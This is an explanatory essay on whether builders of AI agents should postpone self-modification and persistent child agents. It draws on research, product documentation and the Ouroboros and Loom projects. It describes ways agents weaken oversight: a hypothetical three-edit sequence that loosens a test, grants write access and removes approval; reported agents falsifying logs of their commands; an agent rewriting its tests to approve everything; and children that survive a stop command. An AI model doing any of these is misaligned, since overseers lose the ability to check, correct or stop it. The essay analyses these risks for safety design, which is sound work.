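# Postponing self-modifying code and persistent child agents when building AI agents

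## What self-modification and persistent child agents are

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. In *Designing agentic loops*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Builders can also let an agent modify itself or start other agents. Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own memory, prompts, tools, surrounding code or model weights (the numbers in the model set by training). A child agent is one that another agent starts, and it is persistent if it keeps running, or keeps its memory and permissions, after the task or session that created it ends.

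Some designers and alignment theorists (who study how to make AI systems do what people intend) think developers should add self-modification and persistent child agents only after a simpler agent without either has passed its checks. This view has no founding text or settled name. Parts of it appear in research on corrigibility (whether an agent tolerates correction and shutdown), in an older idea of powerful AI that does not improve itself, and in the advice and default settings from people who build agents.

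### A small coding agent

Suppose one developer looks after a tennis club's website, where members book courts. She hands the upkeep to a coding agent, called the maintenance agent. One morning the test for double bookings fails, and she asks the agent to find the cause and fix it.

In an agent loop, a model repeatedly chooses an action and a program carries it out. The program first gives the model a text containing standing instructions, the agent's notes from earlier work, a description of each tool, and the request. The model responds with an action, such as running the failing test again. The program checks the action against its permission rules, runs the test and adds the output to the text. The model reads the longer text and asks to open the file that handles bookings. Some turns later, it has changed two lines and the tests pass. Putting the fix on the live site needs the developer's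 approval, which she gives. The model then returns a closing message instead of an action, and the program stops.

Everything in the story except the model, the website and the developer belongs to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components. Four of them shape what the agent can do: planning, memory, tools, and standing instructions such as "never touch the payments folder". Two more, the sandbox and the permission rules, limit the agent. The sandbox sets which folders and network addresses the agent's processes can reach, and the permission rules determine which actions within those limits need approval. One of the last two components covers tests and logs, and the other handles retries, time limits and saved checkpoints.

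The sandbox and the permission rules can fail separately. The maintenance agent could delete the bookings database without leaving its sandbox if a permission rule is too loose. Even a strict approval rule does not stop a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

An agent that rewrites its harness can change both its abilities and its dangers without changing the model. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 app-programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not equalise computing effort. They also cite OpenAI's report that, in one of its own evaluations, its models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold under a production harness. That result comes from a single evaluation by the developer, so it does not establish a general safety factor.

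### What the agent can change about itself

The table runs roughly from shallow changes to deep ones.

| Layer | A change by the maintenance agent | How long it lasts | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | Records that the developer likes quick fixes | Until someone deletes the note | Anyone who opens the file, though its effect on later decisions is hard to read off |
| Prompts and skills | Rewrites its standing instructions, or saves a procedure for upgrading packages | Every later session that loads the file | Anyone who compares the old and new text |
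| Tools | Writes a script that edits the live database and adds it to its tool list | Until someone takes it off the list | Whoever reviews the list, or else whoever sees the tool's first effects |
| Harness code | Changes the loop so that failed commands repeat fifty times | Every run after the next restart | A code reviewer, if the change passes through one |
| Permissions and tests | Removes the approval step for the live site, or loosens a test | Until someone restores the rule | Possibly nobody, because these parts raise the alarm |
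| Model weights | Trains the model further on the agent's own past work | Until someone loads an earlier copy | Only people who test the agent's behaviour |

Existing systems differ in how much of themselves an agent can change. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent of the same name that rewrites its own harness, and compares it with six other systems. In all seven, the agent can change its prompts and tools. Only Ouroboros and an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, give the agent full access to the core code that runs later tasks; a third gives partial access. The two with full access use different evaluators, meaning the test, benchmark or reviewer that decides whether a change stays. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects by benchmark score, while Ouroboros puts each proposed code change through a review. The comparison doesn't cover access to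 model weights. An agent without that access can still switch to a different model, which Razzhigaev and colleagues list among the ways their system could weaken its own controls.

Depth is only a loose guide to how much trouble a change makes for the people in charge. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, proposes a score for the difficulty of governing a layer:

g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + ε)

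Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse it, and o is how visible it is; ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when visibility is close to zero. An agent's written self-description changes constantly but scores only 0.02, because anyone can read it and restore it. Memory scores 0.61 and weights 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs as illustrations and measured none of them, so the scores are not evidence. The useful part is the ordering, which places memory deeper than self-description, the reverse of the table above. Anyone who compares versions of an instruction file can see that it was rewritten, but a note in memory that the developer likes quick fixes looks harmless, and no reader can tell how it will affect a decision next month.

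Permissions and tests need separate treatment because they are used to catch all the other changes. Gertler and colleagues describe a sequence that fits the maintenance agent well. The agent first edits a test so that unfinished work passes, then gives a new tool write access, and finally switches off the approval requirement for that tool. Each step could have an innocent explanation, but together they weaken the checks and widen the agent's authority, a pattern that Gertler and colleagues call "progressive envelope degradation".

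Ouroboros only partly addresses this. The startup routine and emergency stop are in a separate launcher, outside the code that the agent edits. But the review logic is in the same repository as the rest of the agent, and its protection depends on which of three modes the owner picks. One mode blocks all edits to the repository, another allows ordinary edits but protects the governance files, and the third allows edits even to those files if they pass review.

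### Child agents that end and child agents that stay

If the maintenance agent has to upgrade twenty outside packages, it could start a child to read the release notes so that they don't fill up its own context window (the stretch of text the model can read at once). Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a page in the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, describes this kind of child. A subagent has its own context window, instructions and selection of tools. It does the delegated job within a single session and returns a summary.

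That makes the subagent a temporary child agent, or nearly so. The parent can resume most finished subagents with their full history, even after a restart if the user reopens the session, and transcripts stay on disk for 30 days by default. A subagent can also leave a shell command running after its turn ends. Adding a `memory` field to a subagent's definition gives it a folder that is kept across conversations. Each call still starts a fresh instance, but that instance reads what earlier instances wrote, so the subagent counts as persistent even when no process is running.

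The background session is the plainer case of persistence. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes it as a full conversation that runs under a separate supervisor process, with no terminal window attached. It keeps running after the window is closed, its state survives software updates, and it resumes after the computer sleeps, but a full shutdown stops it. A person normally starts such a session, so it isn't strictly a child agent. But a single shell command can also start one, and as Willison points out, an agent with free use of the shell can do whatever its user could do by typing commands. If the maintenance agent may run any command, it can presumably create a persistent child, even if nobody planned for one.

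Claude Code's agent teams fall between the two. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead session that starts others, called teammates, which work as separate sessions. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* distinguishes the arrangements partly by who receives the results: a subagent reports to the conversation that started it, a background session reports to the user, and teammates message one another. Whether a teammate is persistent depends on what happens to it after the lead finishes. Anthropic warns of known limitations in how teams resume and shut down.

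### What an overseer needs

An agent's overseers are the people and monitoring programs that can inspect, correct or stop it. They need to know what is running, have a way to stop it, and be able to undo what it did.

Claude Code has a screen that lists each background session as working, waiting for input, idle, completed, failed or stopped. But the subagents and teammates that a session starts don't get their own rows, and a small language model writes most of the one-line summaries. If an agent can modify itself, the overseer must also know which version is running. Gertler and colleagues want a record of the configuration at the start of each run, every material change during it, and the configuration at the end. The record should be append-only and outside the agent's control, because an agent that can turn off an approval requirement could also leave that change out of its own log.

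Even a protected log can contain false entries. Gertler and colleagues cite an outside investigation of OpenAI agents under evaluation in July 2026, in which investigators found agents sharing techniques to make the recorded command differ from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. Some agents also tried to alter earlier entries, but the investigators did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

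It is easy to build a stop command that only partly works. If a developer stops a Claude Code subagent and the parent agent then sends it a message, Claude Code does not deliver the message. If the parent stopped the subagent, a later message restarts it. In Ouroboros, a supervisor program reads the stop command before the agent can handle it and ends the whole tree of processes. A child running outside its parent's process tree would keep running after such a command, which is a large part of why people worry about persistent child agents.

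Undoing a change is the hardest of the three. Version control, the standard way of keeping every past state of code, lets a developer restore last week's harness in a minute, but restoring last week's behaviour may take more. Tallam tested this with an agent built on gpt-4.1-mini. The agent's self-description first prescribed caution, and an edited version then prescribed quick, decisive answers. After the agent had gathered memories under the edited version, Tallam restored the cautious text but kept the memories. A second model scored the decisiveness of the agent's answers on five judgement-heavy tasks at 2.0 originally, 7.0 after the edit, and 5.4 after the cautious text was restored, so 68% of the shift survived. With five tasks and one model family, this is only a demonstration, but it is plausible that the retained memories kept the behaviour from fully reverting.

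Rolling back an agent's code doesn't undo its actions in the outside world, such as the maintenance agent emailing every member a wrong booking. Willison advises limiting the damage beforehand by giving the agent credentials that reach only a test system and setting a tight budget on anything that can spend money. He set a $5 limit for one of his own experiments.

### Two meanings of "early"

People who say that an agent should not have these powers early can mean two quite different things.

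They may mean early in the building of one product. Anthropic's labels fit this reading, since it describes agent teams as "experimental and disabled by default" and the screen for background sessions as a "research preview". Razzhigaev and colleagues also write about a single system, which has been changing its own code in a public deployment since February 2026. Tallam, like Gertler and colleagues, discusses agents that people run now and what to record or review in each.

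"Early" may also mean early in the history of powerful AI. An entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the older alignment debate took place, defines "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI as a scenario in which "the first pivotal powerful AI" runs on algorithms that people understand and does not extensively modify itself. The entry's example of a powerful AI is one that can crack protein folding and build nanotechnology.

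The same agent can get opposite verdicts under the two meanings. A company might test its agent for years before letting it rewrite itself, which would satisfy anyone worried about haste in product design. If that agent then became the first with pivotal power, it would still fall outside the LessWrong definition. By contrast, a hobbyist's agent that edits its own code on its first day is premature as a product but irrelevant to the historical question, because nothing pivotal depends on it.

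There are three positions on whether to wait. The first is to postpone both powers and begin with a verified loop, meaning an agent loop with fixed code that has passed tests against stated requirements, such as stopping when told to. Builders would then put each further power behind a gate, a stated condition for switching it on. Razzhigaev and colleagues represent the second position, that an agent may rewrite itself from early on, provided that its changes pass review and that the stop command and spending limit stay out of its reach. The third is that researchers should not confine themselves to designs that never improve themselves, and should study now how an agent's safeguards could survive its own rewriting. The LessWrong entry attributes a similar position to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI.

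## The case for postponing both

The LessWrong entry on "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI, or KANSI, gives the most explicit proposal for a powerful AI that does not rewrite itself. It concerns a far more capable system than the tennis club's maintenance agent, and it does not mention child agents.

### What KANSI forbids

LessWrong's main example uses known algorithms, bans extensive self-modification, and has people continuously monitor the system's processes and the problems it is working on. Its power has to come from somewhere else, such as a very large computing cluster. Because only extensive self-modification is banned, a saved note would probably be acceptable. It is less clear whether a language model counts as a known algorithm, because people understand the procedure that trains one much better than they understand the resulting weights.

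The entry claims that such a design would make large classes of problems "much simpler", and it names three. It doesn't explain why, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct.

- Reflective stability is the question of whether an agent that can change its own reasoning would keep its goals and safeguards. If the agent never rewrites itself, its builders need safeguards that work in one version, not in every version that might follow.
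- Ontology identification means connecting a goal stated in human terms to the agent's own model of the world. A rule against double-booking refers to members and courts. If the agent rebuilds its model in other terms, someone has to work out what now counts as a member.
- Builders may also want to leave out a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computers. They can only expect it to stay out if the system can't add it later.

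A ban on self-modification alone would leave an obvious loophole. An agent barred from improving its own code could write and start a better agent instead. If the new agent kept running after the task ended, the result would be much the same as if the first agent had rewritten itself. This is the main reason to treat self-modification and persistent child agents together.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) nevertheless did not limit its research to KANSI designs. Builders who choose such a design give up any capability that self-improvement would have added, and nobody knows how large that gain would be or at what stage it would come. If the gain is small, a careful project could still reach a decisive level of capability first with reasonable effort and coordination. If it is large, a less careful project gets there first and the restraint achieves little. The entry gives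 this as one reason among several, and warns that an AI intended not to improve itself may end up doing so.

A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute argues that strongly self-modifying agents will become less useful even as they become easier to build, because the world will probably have very powerful AI of other kinds by then. If so, little would be lost by postponing them. But this is a forecast, and it doesn't establish how much self-modification would add in the meantime.

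Four arguments for postponement apply to ordinary agents as well as to pivotal ones. No single text contains them all.

### A test result applies to the version tested

1. A test is evidence about the system that took it.
2. A change to an agent's memory, prompts, tools or code can change its behaviour.
3. So each self-modification weakens the evidence that the agent is safe, until someone tests it again.

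The second premise has good support. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on 169 programming tasks in which one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model. These scores measure ability, but it would be surprising if harness changes didn't also affect safety. Gertler and colleagues conclude that once agents modify their own harnesses, naming the model no longer identifies the system under evaluation.

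They also mention the "rug-pull", an attack in which a tool changes after passing its security check but is still trusted. A self-modifying agent can end up in the same position without any attacker. For example, the maintenance agent could pass its tests in March, rewrite its standing instructions in April, and still have the permissions it had in March.

Persistent child agents widen the gap between what the developer has tested and what is running. Suppose the developer has confirmed that the maintenance agent stops when told to. If the agent later starts a child that watches for new package releases, that test did not cover the child. The child may also be running on instructions that the parent has since replaced, in which case two versions are running and the developer has no evidence that either stops when told to.

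A human developer's update also makes old test results stale, but the team knows when a release will happen and can test it first, whereas a self-modifying agent can change between two steps of one job. This argument for postponement is weaker when retesting is fast and complete. If a developer could repeat every relevant test in a minute after each change, the argument would give her little reason to wait.

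### Faults are harder to trace when the agent changes too

1. To trace a fault, an investigator compares a run that worked with one that failed and looks for the difference.
2. The more things differ, the less the comparison reveals.
3. A self-modifying agent changes itself while it changes the code it is working on, and it may change the tests as well.
4. So builders should first learn how the agent behaves while its own code is fixed.

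Suppose two members arrive for the same court in June. Since the last week without trouble, the maintenance agent has upgraded the booking package, rewritten its instructions, saved a note about quick fixes and changed how it retries failed commands. Any of these four changes, or some combination, could have caused the double booking. Since each can be present or absent, there are sixteen configurations to consider.

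Version control can help the developer find the first bad change, provided she has a reliable test that stays the same throughout and old versions she can fully restore. If the changes form an ordered history, she can test the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the first bad change, and repeat. Ten tests are enough for about a thousand changes. But a test may be unreliable because a language model may respond differently to the same input. Restoring an old version may also be difficult. In Tallam's experiment, restoring an old self-description while keeping the memories did not restore the old behaviour. And if the agent loosened the double-booking test between May and June, the results from those two months aren't comparable.

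People building self-improving systems also raise the need for a fixed measure. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) says a loop with a fixed test works because the target "sits still long enough for 'improvement' to mean something". The essay still goes on to let the test change in graded steps, much as a teacher gives a beginner manageable work before the final exam, so it is evidence that the problem is difficult but doesn't support a ban.

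Even without self-modification, faults in different parts of a harness can look alike. Gertler and colleagues note that an agent can stall because its instructions lack a needed procedure, or go wrong because it retrieved stale information even though its instructions were correct. If the agent doesn't modify itself, a developer can change one part at a time and see what happens.

### Changes can arrive faster than people can review them

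1. Human review prevents harm only if it happens before a change takes effect, or soon enough afterwards to undo it.
2. Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, and more agents produce more changes.
3. When reviewers fall behind, they must hold up the agents, read less carefully or let changes through unread.
4. So an agent should not be able to change its own controls until its overseers can keep up.

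When agents propose more changes each day than people can properly review, the backlog grows by the difference every day. If a maintenance agent proposes twelve changes a day and a developer can review five, she will have 140 unreviewed changes after twenty working days. If the agent also starts two persistent children that work at the same rate, the backlog will be 620.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examines this problem inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The researchers constructed a generic company from public documents, mainly those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its coding agents can edit the company's shared code, and in some cases perhaps the systems that train and evaluate future models. The company has sandboxes, monitoring and human code review. The researchers then applied three methods from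 fields such as aviation and nuclear power to look for accidents that can happen even when every component works.

OpenAI reports that a monitoring model checks about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 180 in that time. In Anthropic's published process, people review roughly thirty summaries a week. Both companies describe monitoring that takes place after a session ends, so a warning can arrive after the code has become part of the shared codebase. In safety engineering, even a correct order to stop the agent is an unsafe control action if it comes too late.

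As agents write more code, the same reviewers have to check more proposed changes. Exceptions to permission rules accumulate, and staff remove alerts that have never caught anything. Each decision may be sensible, but staff make them all under the same pressures, and they all reduce control. A monitor tuned to one model can also become outdated as soon as the company switches to another.

Reviewers also tend to read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reader then checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. This is a bigger problem if the explanations are unreliable. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, one participant estimated that the agent is wrong about why it did something in 10% of cases. The developers in the study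 rarely watched agents as they worked and relied mostly on review afterwards.

Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they can't check agents' work in time. He proposes measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. That seems a better measure than the number of approved changes, which can rise as review gets worse.

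Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data from any company, and they say they have not confirmed that these patterns occur in practice. They also used language models to suggest some of the accident scenarios. Their analysis is best read as a list of plausible ways for review to fail. It covers agents that edit a company's code in general. An agent that edits its own harness is a special case with an extra difficulty, because the code under review may include the review rules.

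### How three acceptable edits remove every safeguard

More reviewers would help with a backlog, but they might not catch the three-edit sequence that Gertler and colleagues call progressive envelope degradation. The table shows this sequence applied to the tennis club.

| Edit by the maintenance agent | Why a reviewer might accept it | Safeguard the reviewer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The double-booking test passes after checking only some of the courts | The full test is slow and often times out | No tool can write to the live bookings |
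| A new tool can write to the live bookings | The agent needs it to repair bad records | A person approves each use |
| The tool no longer needs approval | The developer has approved it forty times without trouble | The double-booking test catches mistakes |

Each safeguard in the last column is removed by another edit. Unfinished work reaches the live bookings unnoticed only if the test is weak, the tool can write and nobody has to approve. Each edit alone leaves other safeguards in place, so a reviewer who compares each one with the original configuration will find all three acceptable, whatever order they come in. A reviewer who examines the whole configuration after each edit would see the problem after the last one.

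Gertler and colleagues want someone to compare the recorded changes with an independent observation of the configuration actually in use, and to flag changes that exceed a stated limit. Carlucci and colleagues found little sign of this in the public record. In the public documents, the companies describe code review of individual changes but do not name anyone responsible for the access rules and command lists that accumulate from those changes. Someone inside each company may well do that job.

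The three-edit example is hypothetical. In the closest real case that Gertler and colleagues offer, the OpenAI incident of July 2026, agents interfered with records of their actions, which is only part of the pattern. The example also doesn't prove that all self-modification must wait. A developer could let the agent edit its prompts while keeping tests and permissions out of its reach. The advantage of postponement is that nobody has to decide correctly at the start what the agent may edit.

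### Adding a capability is easier than withdrawing it

1. A developer who waits can still switch the capability on later, at the cost of a delay.
2. A developer who switches it on and regrets it must find and undo its effects, and some of them may be out of reach.
3. So when she doesn't know whether the capability is safe, and can learn more by waiting, she should wait.

The second premise is particularly plausible for persistent child agents. Switching off the maintenance agent's ability to start children doesn't stop those that already exist. They may hold passwords, have their own scheduled jobs or send reminders that members now depend on. Self-modification has lasting effects too. Carlucci and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent adds code to the codebase, then reads the codebase as context for its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation come to reflect the agent's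 judgement, including any systematic errors, and the company would still have those tests if it withdrew the agent.

Company rules may make withdrawal harder still. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents name an official who can expand a model's internal use before an audit is complete, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Companies' unpublished internal rules may give someone that authority.

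The third line contains the assumption that matters most. Let p be the chance that the capability turns out to be harmful, H the harm and clean-up if it does, D the cost of the delay, and c the chance that checks during the delay would catch the problem. Waiting is worthwhile if

c · p · H > D

Suppose that the developer would lose 12 hours of work by waiting, that p is 20%, and that her checks would catch half of the problems (c = 0.5). If she would lose 100 hours to a failure (H = 100), waiting saves 10 hours on average and isn't worth it. If she would lose 400 hours, waiting saves 40 on average and is clearly worth it. For an AI that could do irreversible damage to the world, H is so large that even a small p can justify a long delay. But if c is zero, waiting gains nothing however large H is, so the argument supports a delay only when people use it for checking.

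### Earlier proposals to begin with limited systems

The physicist and AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed a similar order in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), which compares AI development to building a stone arch. An arch is unstable until it is finished, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed the wood when the arch could stand. Developers would likewise begin with limited autonomous systems that they can prove safe, then use those systems to help model human values and construct safety proofs for more powerful and less limited successors.

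This approach postpones in stages, with a demanding condition for each step. It also lets AI systems help build their successors from early on, which a strict reading of KANSI might not allow. Its main weakness today is that it requires proof. Developers test language-model agents but have no proof of how they will behave in general, so a modern version of the scaffold would have to rest on weaker evidence.

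*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) gives another reason to distrust proofs. A system might prove that each rewrite serves its original goal, and improve itself perfectly towards that goal, when the goal itself was flawed. The paper proposes "experience-based AI", which starts small and grows through teaching. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017) says that such a system's changes to itself must be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The maintenance agent, for example, might add a short new procedure alongside the old one, try it on a few tasks, record the results and drop it if it did badly. A Future of Life Institute article on the project explains that the system phases in a change only when experience supports it.

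This system modifies itself from the beginning, so its designers can't count as supporters of a ban. They want people to postpone giving it power. Steunebrink wants the system's ethical constraints to become stable before a "deadline of control", the point at which it could prevent someone from pressing the off switch, whether by force or by persuasion. People who want to postpone self-modification agree that a system has to be checked before it gains power. They disagree with him about whether it can safely rewrite itself while it is still being educated.

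In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) call self-improvement "fraught with danger" and propose that developers aim for AI that is good at doing research with people. They would keep human researchers involved from the first idea to the experiment. The proposal leaves open when, if ever, an agent might improve itself alone, but it gives developers something to work on in the meantime.

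### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among scientists and policy experts, held a session in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 people signed the resulting statement, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five "red lines", one of which covers both self-modifying code and persistent child agents: no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". The rule applies to exact copies and to new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

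The statement is stricter in one way than a default setting that keeps self-modification off. The words "be able to" concern what a system could do, so an agent that could copy itself would violate the statement even if it had no instruction to do so. The statement is looser in that a person can approve a copy or an improvement at any time, without a simpler agent having to pass its tests first. It also doesn't distinguish temporary children from persistent ones. Read literally, it might cover a subagent that runs on the same model as its parent for two minutes, though the signatories were concerned with catastrophic risk and probably had something more serious in mind.

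The statement comes closest to the postponing view on the burden of proof, which it places on developers. They must convincingly show that their systems will not cross a red line, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asks developers of the most advanced systems to demonstrate this to their national authorities. Under such a rule, developers could not give an agent the power to copy or improve itself just because nobody had shown that the power is dangerous.

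### What builders advise

Some people who build agents recommend the same order for more practical reasons. *Self modification*, a guide for software developers, advises them to start with an agent that does not modify itself and to add self-modification "when you need it". It describes agents that fix their own bugs, add requested features and deploy the result, and calls this a big part of the future. But it describes self-modification as unnecessary for simple single-task agents, highly regulated settings and systems whose behaviour people must be able to audit. Its checklist to complete before enabling self-modification includes approval for code changes and a way to reverse them. Because the guide bases the timing on the developer's need, an agent could begin rewriting itself without having passed any test of how it behaves.

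Hermes Agent is an AI agent that works through the command line and messaging apps. Its planning document, *Future Improvements*, recommends starting with a single tool for delegating tasks to child agents. The parent gives a child a goal, some context and a restricted set of tools, and the child returns a summary. The plan limits concurrent children to three and suggests a spawn depth of at most two, meaning two generations below the first agent. It leaves steering a child while it works and coordinating agents across separate sessions for later.

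The same document gives high priority to memory that lasts across sessions and to letting the agent create, edit and delete its own skills, which are saved procedures for recurring tasks. The agent must ask the user before creating a skill and can't edit the skills that come with the software. The developers are therefore cautious about child agents while moving ahead with two shallow forms of self-modification. They present the limits on child agents mainly as a way to keep delegation simple and prevent runaway recursion, which are much narrower concerns than the ones behind KANSI.

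## The case against postponing

Razzhigaev and colleagues did not postpone self-modification when they built Ouroboros. In the notes to its original version, they report that the agent went through more than 30 self-directed cycles in its first 24 hours, "with zero human intervention". They still want to limit the agent with a review framework that it can't remove.

Other critics argue that even a strictly observed delay would achieve little. They say that ordinary agents already change themselves, that competitors will carry on regardless, and that an agent that can't adapt is less useful.

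### How Ouroboros reviews a change to itself

A change can begin with a bug that the agent meets in ordinary work, a complaint from a user, or a task whose only purpose is to improve the agent. Users can suggest changes, but the agent chooses which ones to pursue. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe the steps that follow:

1. The agent edits its code and stages the edit, which means marking it as ready to save in version control.
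2. An automatic check looks at version numbers, code size and the boundaries around stored data.
3. The software takes a fingerprint of the staged edit, a short code that comes out differently if any character changes.
4. A panel of language models reviews the edit against the agent's constitution, a document of numbered principles. If the owner has chosen "max" mode, another reviewer considers how the edit affects the whole repository.
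5. The software takes the fingerprint again. A mismatch means that the edit changed during the review, so the software abandons the commit.
6. If everything matches and the reviewers approve, the edit becomes part of the code that runs later tasks.

A panel that is too small can't give a clean pass, and any later edit cancels an earlier approval. In "low" mode the panel still has to approve, but nobody reviews the whole repository, so a sequence of edits like the three that removed every safeguard at the tennis club could still pass.

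The panel may also be less independent than it looks. In the April 2026 manual for the desktop version, Razzhigaev and colleagues describe three reviewer slots. An owner with an account at only one model provider can have only two models filling them, and an owner who picks the same model for both main and light work gets that model in all three. The August 2026 paper acknowledges that language-model reviewers can share blind spots with the agent they review.

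The operator has other controls besides the stop command and the spending limit. The operator assigns tasks and chooses models through a private channel, and public messages can't directly trigger a commit, restart or shell command. The operator can also restore an earlier reviewed version without a new review.

The agent may rewrite its tools, its prompts, most of its code and the file that describes its identity, though it may not delete that file. It also may not delete or demote the first five principles of its constitution, one of which gives the operator the final decision on shutdown, rollback and replacement. Ken Huang's newsletter article *Recursive Self-Improvement* defends the general idea, treating the oversight gate as part of a self-improving system "rather than an afterthought".

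### What happened in 161 days

The longest-running public copy of Ouroboros, named Hope, started in February 2026. By 6 August it had dealt with about 3,600 people through voice calls, email, Discord and other channels, and had made 1,085 self-modification commits. That is nearly seven a day, more than the tennis club's developer could review properly. Having language models review the commits removes the backlog, but the operator then has to trust the models.

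Reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of the edits they examined, so the panel does not approve edits automatically. The block rate could be high because the reviewers are careful, because they are fussy, or because the agent proposes a lot of bad edits. It doesn't measure how many harmful edits the panel approved. To estimate that, someone would have to plant edits already known to be bad and count how many the panel approved.

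Razzhigaev and colleagues describe two repairs in detail. After people noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, the agent traced the fault and added a guard against duplicates. Its deep reviews of its own code also kept failing because they contained more text than the reviewing model could read. The agent replaced the code that assembles the material so that the most connected core files stay in and the total fits. This repair seems to have been useful, but it also means that the agent rewrote the procedure that decides what a reviewer of its code sees, and someone who favours postponement would ask how fixed the frame is.

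In a more alarming incident, almost all of an uncommitted worktree, a folder of unfinished changes, disappeared for reasons the paper does not give. A rescue mechanism already in the system activated before an operator reset it. Ordinary rollback would have helped little, because it restores reviewed versions and these changes had never been part of one. Razzhigaev and colleagues take the incident as a reason to separate two kinds of protection. The agent may keep developing ways to preserve its own work, but the supervisor program must always be able to halt, replace or roll back the agent. The separation matters because a mechanism that protects the agent's work from accidents could, after enough rewriting, start preventing the operator from discarding that work.

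The developers also report that no recorded episode involved resistance to shutdown. This is encouraging, but it is their own account of one deployment, and an agent that never resisted may have had no reason to.

### Loom and how little it had proved

Loom is a much smaller project by a developer who publishes under the name lispmeister. Its design, described in *The Prime and the Lab* (2026), has three parts. The Prime is the working agent. The Lab is a temporary copy of the Prime in a container, which is an isolated, disposable environment. The Supervisor is an ordinary program that creates and destroys containers and keeps old versions.

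In the developer's version, a person writes a task file and the Prime requests a Lab. The Lab reads the task, edits the code and commits the result without further guidance. The Prime then fetches the edit, runs the tests outside the container, and promotes or rejects it. A bad edit can break the Lab without affecting the running agent.

The agent was supposed to be able to change everything about itself, including how the Prime tests a Lab, except the format of the messages between its parts. The developer saw the danger that an agent could rewrite its tests to always return "promote", which would let every later edit through untested. He calls this "the alignment problem at small scale". His remedy for the first version was to log every proposal and verdict for a person to review, with a fixed set of tests to come later. Although he is enthusiastic about self-modification, he did part of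 what postponers recommend by leaving child agents and self-started modification out of that version, apparently to get something working sooner.

His next report, *First Light*, is frank about the results. The last five of 17 attempts, or generations, all succeeded, taking 36 seconds on average. But the successes were trivial operations, such as adding a comment or creating a text file. The only exception was an edit that added line numbers to the output of a file-reading tool, and he had orchestrated that one by hand. The Prime promoted anything that passed the tests, so a subtle fault could go unnoticed, and nothing measured whether the software was improving. The software also never checked several of the message formats that were meant to be the fixed part of the design.

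*It Rewrote Itself* (2026), from a day later, describes 17 new generations in which the loop ran by itself, using three models. Sixteen failed. In the one that succeeded, the agent made two private functions public and wrote 63 lines of tests for them. The Prime ran 236 tests, a language model approved the edit, and the process took 56 seconds. The developer had deliberately chosen a safe task that would not change how the agent behaved. Loom therefore shows that the loop can carry a small edit from start to finish, but not that an agent can improve itself repeatedly or that the tests would stop a harmful edit.

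### What people can learn from weak agents

The best argument for starting early is that developers can't show that controls on self-modification are reliable without a self-modifying agent to test them on. If every developer waits, the first such agent that anyone studies will be a strong one, and mistakes will do far more harm than they would today. It would be better to make those mistakes now, on agents that can do little damage.

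Loom offers the closest thing to direct support. Its 142 tests had passed and its pipeline had run simple tasks before the autonomous runs exposed six bugs. In one, the Prime looked for the finished edit before the Supervisor had fetched it. In another, the language-model reviewer rejected a valid edit because it was cluttered with irrelevant changes. The developer writes that none of the six had shown up in unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

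*Agents of Chaos*, a research report on deployed agents, finds little evidence about which failures occur in practice when agents run continuously, deal with real people and can modify their own state. The LessWrong post *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code* argues that existing tools now make it possible to test questions about self-modification.

People who favour postponement can accept nearly all of this, because developers can experiment in a sandbox while delaying deployment. The tennis club's developer, for example, could set up a copy of the website with invented members and bookings, let a copy of the maintenance agent rewrite itself there for a month, and keep the real agent's code fixed. Loom's containers are close to this arrangement, but Hope is not, because it talks to thousands of people.

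The early adopters reply that a sandbox leaves out real users, who were the ones to notice Hope's duplicate messages. Some faults will appear only in deployment, however long the experiment lasts. That isn't a reason to skip the sandbox, because the same is true of fixed agents, and developers usually respond by deploying gradually, to a few users and with few permissions.

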